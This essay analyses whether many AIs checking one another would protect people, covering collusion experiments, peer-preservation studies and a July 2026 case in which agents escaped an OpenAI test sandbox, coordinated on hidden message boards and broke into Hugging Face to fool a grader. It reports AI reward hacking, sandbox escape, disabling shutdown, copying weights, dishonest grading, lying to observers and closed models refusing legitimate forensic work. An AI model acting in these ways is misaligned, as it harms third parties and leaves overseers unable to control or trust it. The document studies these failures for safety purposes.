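LeCun argues as if q were high and a majority of good AIs were enough. Yudkowsky and Soares think q is close to zero under current methods, so the number of successes needed matters little to them. Bengio treats q as unknown and doubts that a good majority would always find countermeasures in time.

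In a middle case, where defenses stop four out of five misaligned AIs, the chance that none of the ten developers causes a catastrophe is (1 − 0.2 × (1 − q))^10. At q = 0.9 that is 82%, compared with 35% if all ten AIs had to be aligned. At q = 0.1 it would be 14%, but the defenses would probably be worse too, with so few aligned AIs to help.

Publishing weights also increases the number of developers, because anyone who retrains a downloaded model becomes responsible for the alignment of the result. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that people have retrained thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and that even well-meant retraining can bring out harmful behavior. If 1,000 groups modify a published model and each has an independent 99.9% chance of keeping it aligned, the chance that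 all of them do is only 37%, though it is practically certain that most do. So openness makes it matter much more whether the standard is that all models are aligned or only that most are.

### When developers fail together

The calculation assumes that each developer's success is independent, which is surely wrong. Developers read the same research, hire one another's employees and train their models in similar ways. If all ten used one method that had a 90% chance of working for everybody and a 10% chance of failing for everybody, the chance that a majority would succeed and the chance that all ten would succeed would both be 90%. If outcomes were equally likely to depend on a shared method like this or to be independent, a majority would succeed 95% of the time and all ten 62%.

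Sharing methods therefore weakens the claim that most AIs will almost certainly be good, but it makes it more likely that everyone succeeds. At q = 0.1, it also makes even one good AI unlikely, because nobody succeeds in nine cases out of ten.

Running more copies of an AI does not necessarily add independent chances of getting a good one. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that if one to five companies each run a million copies of their one to three smartest AIs, "basically 10 minds" get to decide almost everything. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* warns that a failure shared by many copies is hard to spot because it can look exactly like agreement. For example, if a bank asks five copies of a model whether a payment is safe, all five may confidently approve an unsafe payment because they share the same blind spot.

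Evidence from 2026 suggests that the leading developers do have similar problems. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, an essay in favor of slowing AI development, says Google disclosed that its Gemini model hacked three companies during testing in May. It also cites an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which leading models did things that outside evaluators would consider problematic. This doesn't prove a common cause, since the companies might have made separate mistakes and they all give their models similar work, including hacking tests. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that one developer's failure would be an isolated case among many successes.

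### What practice has taught so far

Those incidents are weaker evidence about q than their number suggests. An AI that behaves properly in 99.9% of tasks will misbehave a thousand times in a million tasks. Its owner could still fairly call it steerable, and most users find today's models steerable in this sense. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept all of this, because their prediction is about AIs that could win if they turned on people. LawAI's essay also says that today's models are not yet willing or able to do things like shut down the power grid of the northeastern United States.

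Advocates of openness also expect q to rise because outsiders can study open models and learn how alignment fails. Casper and colleagues cite DeepSeek's R1, whose release let independent researchers do safety work on a model close to the best. Bengio also concedes this point in his talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, where he says his own group uses leading open models. He wrote in 2024 that open-sourcing the systems of the time was plausibly better for safety than keeping them closed, because they did not yet seem capable of catastrophe.

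Some of this research may make open models themselves safer. Developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it and nobody can simply reactivate the knowledge. Casper and colleagues describe experiments in which filtering greatly reduced models' knowledge of topics related to biological weapons. In one, filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, though it also removed many harmless documents. Another attempt, on OpenAI's gpt-oss, was ineffective. Filtering also works better against misuse than against misalignment, because an AI that knows nothing about viruses can still deceive its owner.

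Learning from mistakes is a good method as long as the mistakes can be reversed, which gives developers of closed models an advantage. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version. It could not have done that with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which Casper and colleagues say people download more than 3 million times a month.

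OpenAI's treatment of its Astra model in August 2026 is evidence for both sides. The company slowed the model's release, tightened security around it and paused internal work that did not meet the new requirements, because the model might have reached the company's "critical" threshold for hacking ability. Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* calls this the first time an AI company had publicly said it was limiting its own use of a model. OpenAI was already dealing with an attack on Hugging Face by one of its agents, which was meant to stay inside an isolated test environment. Platformer reports that the company's agents had coordinated their escape on secret message boards and recreated the boards after OpenAI deleted them.

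The optimistic interpretation is that a company will hold back a valuable model when it sees a warning sign. Altman wrote that OpenAI still meant to make Astra generally available, but needed longer to do it safely. The warning about Astra concerned its abilities rather than its alignment, but holding back models that fail alignment tests could greatly raise q, the chance that a developer's model is aligned. Suppose a developer starts with q = 0.9, its tests catch 90% of misaligned models and wrongly reject none, and it replaces each rejected model until one passes. The chance that the released model is aligned is then 0.9/0.91, or about 99%. If ten developers did this, the chance that all ten released models are aligned would rise from 35% to 90%.

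But the attack on Hugging Face is evidence that a company with years of practice can still fail to control its own agents, even during a test. Alignment tests would also help much less if q started at 0.1, because the chance that a model that passed was aligned would be 0.1/0.19, or 53%. They would help even less if more capable AIs learned to recognize them, and they don't protect people from a developer who skips them. OpenAI's decision is good evidence that a company will sometimes delay a model for safety, but much weaker evidence that every developer would. It also gives little evidence about whether models that pass today's tests would stay loyal with far greater abilities.

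Outside researchers could also continue their work if developers did not publish every model. Bengio would give trustworthy researchers controlled access to a model's code, with technical barriers to stop them from taking it away. In comments to an American government advisory committee, he recommended open research on safety and classified research on countermeasures against rogue AIs. Publishing safety methods would raise q for everybody, including careless developers who would never have done the work themselves. Researchers would still depend on the companies or governments that decided who counted as trustworthy, which would be a serious problem if they needed to criticize them.

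### When spreading AI helps and when it hurts

In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, Beren (2026) contrasts a future in which one AI controls everything with one in which many AIs of roughly equal power coexist. In the first, alignment must succeed on the only attempt, and even if it does, whoever controls the AI may be dangerous.

That danger grows as AI becomes more obedient. Fisher, in *Liberty by Design*, points out that most soldiers would refuse an order to fire on civilians, which limits what a commander can do. He argues that a fully automated army would remove this limit. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* adds that an organization with ultimate power attracts ruthless people to the top and would probably test its AI less thoroughly than a field of rivals would. If so, concentrating AI could also lower q.

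Suppose that each developer's AI has probability q of being aligned, and that the controller of a single aligned AI has a 30% chance of abusing its power. Suppose also that spreading AI among ten independent developers removes the danger of abuse, an assumption that favors the advocates. A single controller then gives a good outcome with probability 0.7q. If a majority of aligned AIs is enough to protect people, spreading AI is better when q is above about 0.5. If all ten AIs must be aligned, it is better only when q is above 0.96. Raising the chance of abuse to 60% lowers these thresholds to about 0.4 and 0.9.

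Wide distribution therefore protects people if alignment is easy and the main danger is somebody abusing power. If alignment is unsolved, each additional developer is another chance of producing an AI that nobody controls. This explains much of the bad temper in the debate, since each side sees the other's precaution as reckless. Developers who share methods may succeed or fail together. If all ten were certain to do so, ten would be no riskier than one, and spreading AI would be better whatever q was. But people who download a model can change it, so publishing weights tends to weaken this link between developers' outcomes.

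Mark Zuckerberg's August 2026 manifesto, *The Future is for Everyone*, assumes the favorable case. He wrote that people and institutions with competing interests "naturally check and balance each other", and that everyone should receive superintelligence. Platformer's columnist, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, objects that Zuckerberg treats safety as a question of who has the AI when the harder question is whether anybody can control it. Zuckerberg did propose monitoring in case the risk of losing control grew quickly, but monitoring can't bring back a model that people have already downloaded.

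Other opponents of concentrated power take misalignment more seriously. Konwinski's *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026) accepts that advanced AI could help people make biological weapons, but objects to a handful of private companies deciding who may work on the best models. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026), an essay by an AI safety researcher, argues that no party, not even an aligned AI, should have a monopoly on intelligence. It compares this with the American system of checks and balances, which has not depended on virtuous presidents.

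Society can avoid giving one AI a monopoly without giving everyone a copy. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* concludes that people could survive with a small number of human-controlled superintelligences, such as a handful under a few governments. In the calculation above, two developers at q = 0.9 both succeed 81% of the time, compared with 35% for all ten. Bengio prefers a similar arrangement, in which the few organizations able to build such systems would have to share control with outside representatives and submit to public scrutiny. If q is 0.1, however, even a single trustworthy developer fails 90% of the time. Soares rejects the choice between one developer and many, and wants an international ban on research toward superintelligence.

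### Obedient AIs that still push people aside

Even if AIs were perfectly aligned, humanity could still die out without any single person or AI being the cause. The AI researcher Andrew Critch told stories of how this might happen in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, published in 2021.

In the main story, technology companies sell software that recommends profitable decisions, and managers find that it can do nearly all their work. Companies that keep human managers fall behind. The automated companies trade with one another ever faster, until they can get materials, machines and electricity without outside help. They sell people plenty of cheap goods, so nobody can easily show a court that they are doing harm. People eventually agree that the companies are working against humanity's long-term interests, but by then people depend on them too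 heavily to shut them down. The companies gradually use up or destroy the farmland, water and oxygen that humans need.

Critch then tells other versions of the story. In one, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate and regulators demand more detailed reports, but countries with looser rules boom and the stricter ones relax theirs. The ending stays the same because competition keeps pushing in one direction. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If somebody distracts one walker, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. Similarly, aligning or shutting down one company's AI might change very little.

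The story is less convincing as a warning about obedient AI than it first appears, because the companies' real objectives are opaque products of training, which is a form of misalignment. AIs that truly served the shareholders would have to take into account that shareholders need breathable air.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that depends less on this. It argues that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because those systems need human labor. Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the US economy, and about 60% of national income goes to workers. If AI replaces workers, most people lose their main source of income and their power to strike. A government funded by taxes on AI companies also has less reason to listen to its citizens.

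People could lose influence without getting poorer, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. If output grew tenfold while labor's share of it fell from 60% to 6%, total wages would stay the same, and workers as a group could buy as much as before. In a worse case, AIs outbid people for land and energy, and many people can no longer afford necessities.

Good AIs offer little protection here because there is no bad AI for them to stop. An honest AI may tell a company's owner that requiring human approval for each decision is slowing the business down and that competitors have stopped doing it. The owner can follow this good advice and still help cause a result nobody wants. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that methods for aligning individual AIs with their designers' intentions are not enough, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process.

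*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption. Voters losing their jobs would have a strong reason to interrupt it. Kulveit and colleagues answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, so people might act too late. Windows on Theory questions whether markets must force people to hand over control, because an economy ultimately depends on what humans value and legislators can trade some efficiency for autonomy. That is a good answer for a country deciding whether to keep human judges, but much less reassuring for an army whose rival has stopped waiting for human decisions.

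The objection counts against unrestrained competition more than against open weights. Half a dozen companies with closed models could push people out of decisions just as thoroughly, and would probably keep more of the profits. Open models would let more people own the automated businesses, but each business would have more competitors to keep up with. Critch proposes both to make AIs care about keeping humans involved and to reduce the competitive pressure through arrangements that reward cooperation. A company could do the first on its own, but would need its rivals to agree to the second.

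## Whether AIs would check one another or combine

The fifth premise of the good-AI argument is that good AIs neither join bad ones nor fail together with them. David Brin hoped that AIs with different interests would expose one another's misdeeds, as rival lawyers and businesses do. Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks very capable AIs would do better by combining against people and dividing the gains.

### Why different aims might not keep AIs apart

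In a 2022 exchange with the engineer Eric Drexler, Yudkowsky imagined 20 AIs much smarter than people. He thought it arrogant to suppose that people could make the AIs inform on one another if all of them could get more by cooperating.

Two AIs with quite different plans for the world could still have reason to combine. If both stay obedient, people may eventually switch them off, and neither plan happens. If they seize control together and toss a coin to decide whose plan to carry out, each has a 50% chance of success. Counting success as 1 and failure as 0, the coin toss is worth 0.5 to each AI, while obedience is worth 0. But if their aims are exact opposites, so that each counts the other's success as −1, the coin toss is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1), or 0, and they gain nothing by combining. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could build a pair with exactly opposite aims using current methods,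 which give developers too little control over an AI's aims.

People could try to offer AIs more for exposing a takeover plot than they could expect to gain by joining it. If a takeover has a 50% chance of success and 20 AIs would share the world equally, each can expect 2.5% of it. An AI would do better by informing if people reliably gave it 3%. Each additional plotter reduces the others' shares, which makes informing more attractive.

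Yudkowsky answered that an AI could model how another AI reasons, and cooperate only if it expected cooperation in return. People can't read an AI's intentions well enough to do this, so they couldn't tell a sincere informer from one that was helping the plot. If they could, he pointed out, they could strike a bargain with a single AI and wouldn't need 20. His argument therefore depends on AIs being much better at predicting one another than people are at predicting AIs. That is plausible for copies of one model, but less obvious for AIs that different developers have trained differently.

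### Drexler's six conditions

Drexler thinks collusion is fragile among AIs that differ enough and know little about one another. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) lists six conditions that make collusion easier and six that make it harder.

| | Collusion is easier if | Collusion is harder if |
|---|---|---|
| Number | few AIs have to take part | many have to take part |
| Defectors | the plot survives when some AIs refuse | a single refusal ruins it |
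| Similarity | the AIs share histories and aims | their histories differ and their aims conflict |
| Communication | any AI can contact any other | information passes only through limited channels |
| Decisions | the AIs meet repeatedly and see what the others did | each AI decides once and sees little |
| Shared knowledge | all the AIs know that they are in this situation, and know that the others know | they lack this shared knowledge |

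For example, a hospital might have ten AIs from different developers review a program that another AI wrote, and reward each one for finding faults. The reviewers can't exchange messages, have no memory of earlier reviews, and aren't told how many other reviewers there are. A reviewer can keep a back door in the program hidden only if the other nine also stay silent. If each reviewer independently has a 30% chance of reporting the back door, the chance that all ten stay silent is 0.7^10, or about 3%. If the reviewers were ten copies of one model that always decided alike, that chance would be 70%.

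Drexler argued that engineers have ordinary reasons to build systems this way, since varied critics catch more mistakes and sparse communication avoids unwanted dependencies. In his later restatement, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he asked what would make collusion a losing strategy for even the most self-interested AI. He was answering the claim that collusion is inevitable, so he only needed to show that some arrangements would prevent it.

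In Drexler's arrangements, a designer decides what each AI sees, remembers and can say to the others. He was writing mainly about systems that answer questions. LeCun's AI police would act on their own in a world without such a designer, where AIs can contact one another over the internet and many keep records of past dealings. There would be many of them, which meets the first condition, but the second could easily work against the defenders. One honest reviewer can stop a plot to hide a back door, but one honest AI can't stop an attack that needs only a tenth of the world's AIs unless it finds out early and somebody acts on its warning.

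Drexler's case therefore supports a carefully built system of checks much better than it supports wide distribution by itself. Open weights could still help build such a system, because an organization that runs downloaded models on its own computers can combine models from several developers and control exactly what each one remembers. A large company could do the same with closed models if the developers gave it that control.

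Yudkowsky accepted that fairly weak AIs might fail to cooperate with one another, but asked how people could use them to stop stronger AIs from destroying the world six months later. Drexler would use them to design defenses, plan, and stage mock attacks, so that physical protections were in place before the stronger AIs arrived. Yudkowsky also disliked training AIs to catch one another lying, because such AIs have to think about deception all the time. He would feel safer, though still not safe, with one AI that thought only about a single engineering problem.

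Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, takes a position between them. In *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, he compares humanity to an eight-year-old who must hire somebody to run a company. The child can't judge the candidates directly but might get them to criticize one another, and would then need to check only some basic facts. Karnofsky calls this "AI checks and balances" and says only that it might work even if no AI would be safe on its own. He lists it beside other hopes, such as limiting an AI's authority or knowledge. Treating an uncertain safeguard as one of several is sensible, but nobody can impose such limits on every copy of a downloaded model.

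### Testing the conditions

Economists have tested several of these conditions by having AIs set prices. If two sellers both charge high prices, each can gain by undercutting the other once, after which the other may retaliate with low prices for good. Suppose a seller earns 10 a month while both keep prices high, 14 in the month it undercuts, and 8 a month once they compete. If it values each month's profit at δ times the previous month's, cooperation pays when

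10/(1 − δ) ≥ 14 + 8δ/(1 − δ),

which means that δ must be at least 2/3. A seller that cares only about this month has a δ of zero and always undercuts. This is why repeated dealings help collusion, and why Drexler wanted AIs to make one-off decisions. Retaliation also requires a seller to notice the undercutting, so hiding information makes collusion harder.

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of market with agents built mainly on the open model DeepSeek-R1. The agents were told to maximize profit and could not communicate with one another.

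| Sellers | Prices above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient models | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more data on prices than the other | 7% |
| One model, one simpler program that learns by trial and error | 2–8% |
| One larger model, one smaller | 21% |
| Three patient models | 36% |
| Four patient models | 11% |
| Five patient models | 3% |

The results mostly support Drexler. Differences in information, aims and basic design all weakened collusion, and five sellers never sustained it. But adding a third seller raised prices, and a difference in model size had little effect because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead. If this holds more widely, pairing a strong closed model with a weaker open one would be a poor safeguard. The experiment provides less evidence about AIs betraying their owners, because the agents were pursuing the profits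 their owners had asked for.

*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) examined what keeps collusion going once it has started. Two agents each checked some code, then approved or rejected the other's work. The rules allowed approval only after reading the partner's complete log, but the logs were far too long to fit in the messages the agents could send, so the only correct response under the rules was to reject. But the agents were rewarded for correctly judging whether the work was sound, so approving usually earned a higher reward than rejecting. Once both agents had approved each other's work twice, Cahyono saved their history and restarted them from that point under different conditions.

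When Cahyono told the agents that the rewards had stopped, pairs of GPT-6-Luna still approved each other's work in 56% of rounds, pairs of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 100% and pairs of Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite in 97%. Wiping both agents' memories ended the collusion in every case. Replacing one agent also ended it when there was no reward, because the newcomer always followed the rule. When the reward was still on and the newcomer was a different model, collusion returned within five rounds in 69 of 90 runs.

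This supports Drexler's emphasis on memory, but it is a reason not to rely on a mixture of models that all have the same incentive. "Collusion" is a harsh word for what the agents did, since nobody could have approved anything under that rule. The agents had learned to ignore an impossible requirement but not to cover for bad work. When Cahyono lifted the message limit and planted faulty code, agents that had been colluding approved it in only 2 of 135 cases.

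The evidence that models collude without any incentive is weaker. In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave two members of a cooperative team a private channel and tested 19 models on tasks such as sharing out work and transferring hospital patients. With 11 of the models, the pair did better relative to its teammates than it did without the channel. If the channel made no difference, about half the models would still show some gain by chance, and 11 or more would do so about a third of the time. When the researchers told the pair to maximize its own reward, the number rose to 15, which chance would produce only about 1% of the time. Current models can therefore collude when asked to, although some agents in the study planned to collude and then often didn't act on the plan. Most of the teams consisted of copies of one model, so the experiment provides little evidence about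 mixed teams.

### Failing together without an agreement

AIs can let a bad act through without colluding. If five checkers each miss 10% of bad acts, and their misses are independent, all five will miss only one bad act in 100,000 (0.1^5). But if a common flaw blinds all of them to 2% of bad acts, all five will miss about one in 50, even if each still misses 10% overall and their other misses are independent.

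| Checkers | All miss, if independent | All miss, with a common flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 2.0% |
| 10 | one in 10 billion | 2.0% |

Adding more checkers of the same kind after the third barely lowers the failure rate. Replacing one of the five with a checker that lacks the flaw and independently misses 10% of bad acts cuts the rate from 2% to 0.2%.

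An attacker makes the problem worse by deliberately looking for the flaw. If the checkers all run the same open model, the attacker can download it and test as many attacks as they like in private. Once they find the 2% it misses, they can use those attacks every time.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how much different models' errors overlap, using their answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. It counted how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong, which excludes the easy questions that every good model gets right. The overlap was substantial, and greater between more accurate models. Some of this may come from badly written questions, which good models would answer "wrongly" in the same way. But if the trend also holds for spotting attacks, checkers will tend to become more alike in what they miss as they improve.

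Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, found similar convergence where there was no right answer. They gave more than 20 models questions like those in a classic game, in which two people who can't communicate win a prize if they name the same number from 1 to 100. Random choices would match 1% of the time, but people often settle on 1, 50 or 100 because those numbers stand out. To measure agreement, Aharon and colleagues calculated the chance that two randomly chosen players gave the same answer,

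Σ mⱼ(mⱼ − 1) / [n(n − 1)],

where n is the number of players and mⱼ is the number who chose answer j. The main comparison used seven open-weight models and questions that people in Amsterdam and Nottingham had answered earlier. When the instruction was simply to pick an answer, the models agreed with one another more than people did. When it was to coordinate, they remained competitive on the Amsterdam questions but did clearly worse than people on the Nottingham ones. Models from the same family agreed substantially more.

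This weakens the case for relying on limited communication alone, since models can make the same choice without communicating. But it is also some evidence against Yudkowsky's view of how AIs would predict one another. More reasoning didn't help OpenAI's gpt-oss models coordinate and sometimes made them worse at it. The larger model often reasoned at length and then chose arbitrarily, for example by picking the first option in a shuffled list. The result favors Drexler only slightly, because these models are far weaker than the AIs Yudkowsky had in mind and had nothing to gain beyond matching answers.

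Open weights could make AI more varied or more uniform. They let a hospital use Chinese and American models side by side, which adds variety if the developers used different data and methods. But retraining a published model is far cheaper than building a leading one from scratch, and a thousand versions of one model may still share most of their blind spots. The risk of shared failure depends much more on the number of independently developed base models than on the number of downloads, so half a dozen closed models could provide more variety than thousands of descendants of one open model.

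### Whether models protect or report one another

An AI checking another AI can also notice a problem and hide it. In spring 2026, researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz reported that AI models sometimes did this to keep another AI from being shut down, a behavior they called "peer preservation". *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes their experiments with seven models, three of them open-weight.

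The researchers gave each model a job at a fictional AI company, such as grading another AI's work or managing the files that held that AI's weights. Doing the job properly would lead to the other AI's shutdown. The instructions never mentioned protecting the other AI, and the model learned about their relationship from documents it read on the job. All seven models protected the other AI at significant rates. Some raised its scores above the threshold for shutdown, altered the shutdown settings or copied its weights to another server. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials in which it had previously worked well with the other AI, and Gemini 3 Pro copied the weights in up to 97% of trials. Some models graded dishonestly only when they thought nobody was watching.

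Claude Haiku 4.5, by contrast, usually refused the job openly, calling the shutdown unethical and arguing that the other AI deserved an appeal. An owner could at least see this refusal and give the job to somebody else.

The setting was artificial, and the models may have been acting out a familiar kind of story. They may also have learned an overly broad idea of harm in safety training, or they may actually prefer to keep AIs running. Dawn Song, who led the research, said her team did not know why the models behaved this way. Google DeepMind had found that models almost never schemed to save themselves unless the prompt stressed how important their goal was, but Song said her prompts contained no such language. Her team also ran the file-copying test with ordinary software for building AI agents, and Gemini 3.1 Pro frequently copied the weights there too.

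The good-AI argument depends on how models treat dangerous AIs, but the other AI in these experiments was usually just doing poor work. A model that protects an incompetent AI might still report one that was attacking a hospital. More worryingly, all seven models gave some protection even to AIs that had been hostile or uncooperative toward them, though much less than to trusted partners. A defensive AI with the same tendency might be slow to recommend shutting down a rogue one.

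Research on whether AIs report wrongdoing is still early. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) describes WhistleBench, which tests how likely a model is to pass information to compliance staff, officials or journalists without its user's permission. The paper stresses that whistleblowing involves breaking rules, so it isn't simply a virtue to train into a machine. Owners of defensive AIs could avoid much of this difficulty by ordering those AIs to report any AI that misbehaves. The Berkeley and Santa Cruz experiments are less encouraging about such orders, because the AIs' assigned task already included grading the other AI honestly.

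Owners also shouldn't rely on what an AI tells them about its dealings with other AIs. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) offered competing agents a secret tool for cooperating with a partner. Some accepted it and then publicly denied having it, almost always when the observer could see their statements but not the system's records. Those records can expose such a lie only if someone keeps and can inspect them.

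## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 as a test

Experiments like these can only suggest how AIs will treat one another outside a laboratory, but a real case occurred in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when hundreds of the agents got past the controls that isolated them and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face then used an open-weight model to work out what the agents had done, after closed models had refused much of the work. Advocates of open AI cite those refusals, while their critics point out that a leading laboratory had failed to control its own agents.

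### Five days in July

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent has to use to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI wanted to know the most its models could do, so it had turned off the filters that normally stop them from hacking. On July 7 it resumed the tests, and its researchers launched tens of thousands of agents.

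OpenAI says the agents first reached the public internet on July 8. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on July 27, reconstructs what followed. Its summary, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on July 9 and 14:14 UTC on July 13. The daily totals come from *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT services company noze.

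| Date | Recorded actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday, July 9 | 3,779 | Getting out of the test environment and setting up a base elsewhere |
| Friday, July 10 | 1,135 | Looking for ways into Hugging Face |
| Saturday, July 11 | 7,677 | Entering its production systems |
| Sunday, July 12 | 3,892 | Moving through its internal network |
| Monday, July 13 | 1,130 | Taking more data, until Hugging Face cut off access |

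The agents gained administrator-level access to part of Hugging Face's systems and downloaded four private collections of code. The only customer content they opened was five datasets that seem connected to hacking tests. Hugging Face found no tampering with the models it offers the public. Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that findings like these are narrower than they sound. For example, finding no bulk copying in the logs that Hugging Face reviewed doesn't prove that no data left its systems.

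### How much the defenders prevented

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give the most detailed account of the agents' side in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published on August 26. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR and Ryan Greenblatt at Redwood Research, two organizations that study the risks of advanced AI. By their reconstruction, the agents first read private data from Hugging Face's servers around 04:40 UTC on Saturday and first ran their own commands there around 16:00. According to noze, the agents had administrator access to several groups of machines by 22:43.

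Hugging Face staff would therefore have had less than seven hours after the first commands, on a Saturday, to stop the agents before the worst of the intrusion. The agents had taken 94% of their recorded actions by the end of Sunday, and they took the last one about 46 hours after their first commands.

Several of Hugging Face's security tools raised alerts during the attack, but noze reports that the alerts had too low a priority and that nobody connected them in time. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week.

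Cutting off access did prevent further harm. On Monday, agents had altered code in a private Hugging Face repository and proposed adding the change to the main version, but the change never reached users. Some agents didn't realize they had been locked out. One concluded that the service was probably overloaded and decided to wait for it to recover.

Two other things, both unrelated to Hugging Face's defenses, limited the damage. At around 01:30 UTC on Sunday, a large share of the agents, including the most important organizers of the attack, stopped running at once. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably ended their runs, but they don't know what it was. The agents also made little effort to destroy anything, though an attacker who wanted to delete everything would have had most of a weekend to do it. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*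 (Forlini, 2026) quotes Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who noticed that whenever the agents sent a destructive command to the company's cloud systems, they requested only a simulation.

### What the defenders' AI did

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday, July 16, describes two jobs that AI did for the company. The first was detection, in which a language model separated real security warnings from everyday noise, and connecting those warnings revealed the intrusion. The company wrote that it had detected the attack "earlier this week", so probably on Monday, the day the attack ended.

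The second job was forensic analysis of what the agents had done. Hugging Face first tried leading closed models through their developers' services, which required sending them large quantities of real attack commands. The safety filters blocked the requests because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. Forlini identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused "a large part of that work".

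Hugging Face then ran Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own computers and used it to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job it would have expected to take days. The agents had disguised much of their traffic, and GLM-5.2 helped decode it. Running the model in-house also meant that the attack data, including the stolen passwords and keys, did not have to leave the company.

Press reports often confused the detection of the attack with the forensic analysis. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, wrote that the company had used GLM-5.2 to detect the attack. The headline of Shen (2026), *China’s Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue*, credited the model with containing it (Zhipu is another name for Z.ai). Hugging Face's disclosure credits GLM-5.2 only with the forensic analysis and does not name the detection model, which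 could have been open or closed.

The good-AI argument is about detecting and stopping bad AIs, but GLM-5.2's documented contribution was mainly to explain what one group of them had done. Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs only while it was shutting the agents out, and a complete record of an attack doesn't exist until the attack is over.

Even so, reconstructing an attack can prevent the next one. noze reports that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that decoding uncovered. If Hugging Face had replaced only the passwords and keys it found by simple search, the rest might still have worked for anyone who had them.

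It is also encouraging that GLM-5.2 could do this, since it trailed the best closed models at hacking and the attack came mostly from an unreleased OpenAI model. An investigator can reread a log as often as needed, so a weaker model may be able to explain an attack it could not have stopped.

### Cheating on a test

Hugging Face had the agents' commands but little of their reasoning, and guessed that they had come to steal solutions to their test. OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues about 1,300 transcripts that included the reasoning, and these suggest that the agents had a stranger motive.

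Many of the agents had impossible tasks. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but some found they could leave messages in a service they shared. Within hours of setting up this message board, they found a general way to work out the flag for any task. But after reading a paper about the test, they believed an automatic grader would check their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They set out to fool the grader and hoped data on Hugging Face would show them how it worked.

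OpenAI's grader made no such check. An agent could have received a perfect score by submitting the flag it had already worked out, so the agents didn't need to attack Hugging Face.

The agents' motives varied. Wijk and colleagues had an AI classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several motives for each. It identified interest in the grader in 97 cases, in solutions or records of earlier attempts in 89, and in helping other agents in 21. The main motive was learning about the grader for about 60 agents and finding solutions or records for about 30. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully.

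About 1,200 agents used the main message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Around 700 joined the attack. Of the 533 active on the board while the attack was growing, more than 90% took part.

The agents were surprisingly well organized. The agent that started the board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger computing budget, and the newcomer assigned work to hundreds of others. It had some of them find agents that had almost used up their budgets and recruit them to run experiments that could ruin the recruits' own chances of passing. One recruit was reluctant but went ahead after another agent told it that its sacrifice would save hundreds.

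### Agents that objected

Most of the agents the investigators checked understood that OpenAI had not intended what they were doing, and some hesitated. One concluded that the attack on Hugging Face was malicious and stayed out of it. Another decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk, but kept using stolen access. A third asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset from an account it had no right to use. Another agent vetoed the plan as manipulation of a real person, and the third agent obeyed.

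These objections rarely changed what happened. One agent acknowledged in its reasoning that the attack was out of bounds, then continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

The investigators searched all the transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered telling a human, and none that did. Some thought reporting wasn't their job, and others saw no easy way to reach anyone. Several raised their concerns on the message board instead, apparently treating the other agents as the proper authority.

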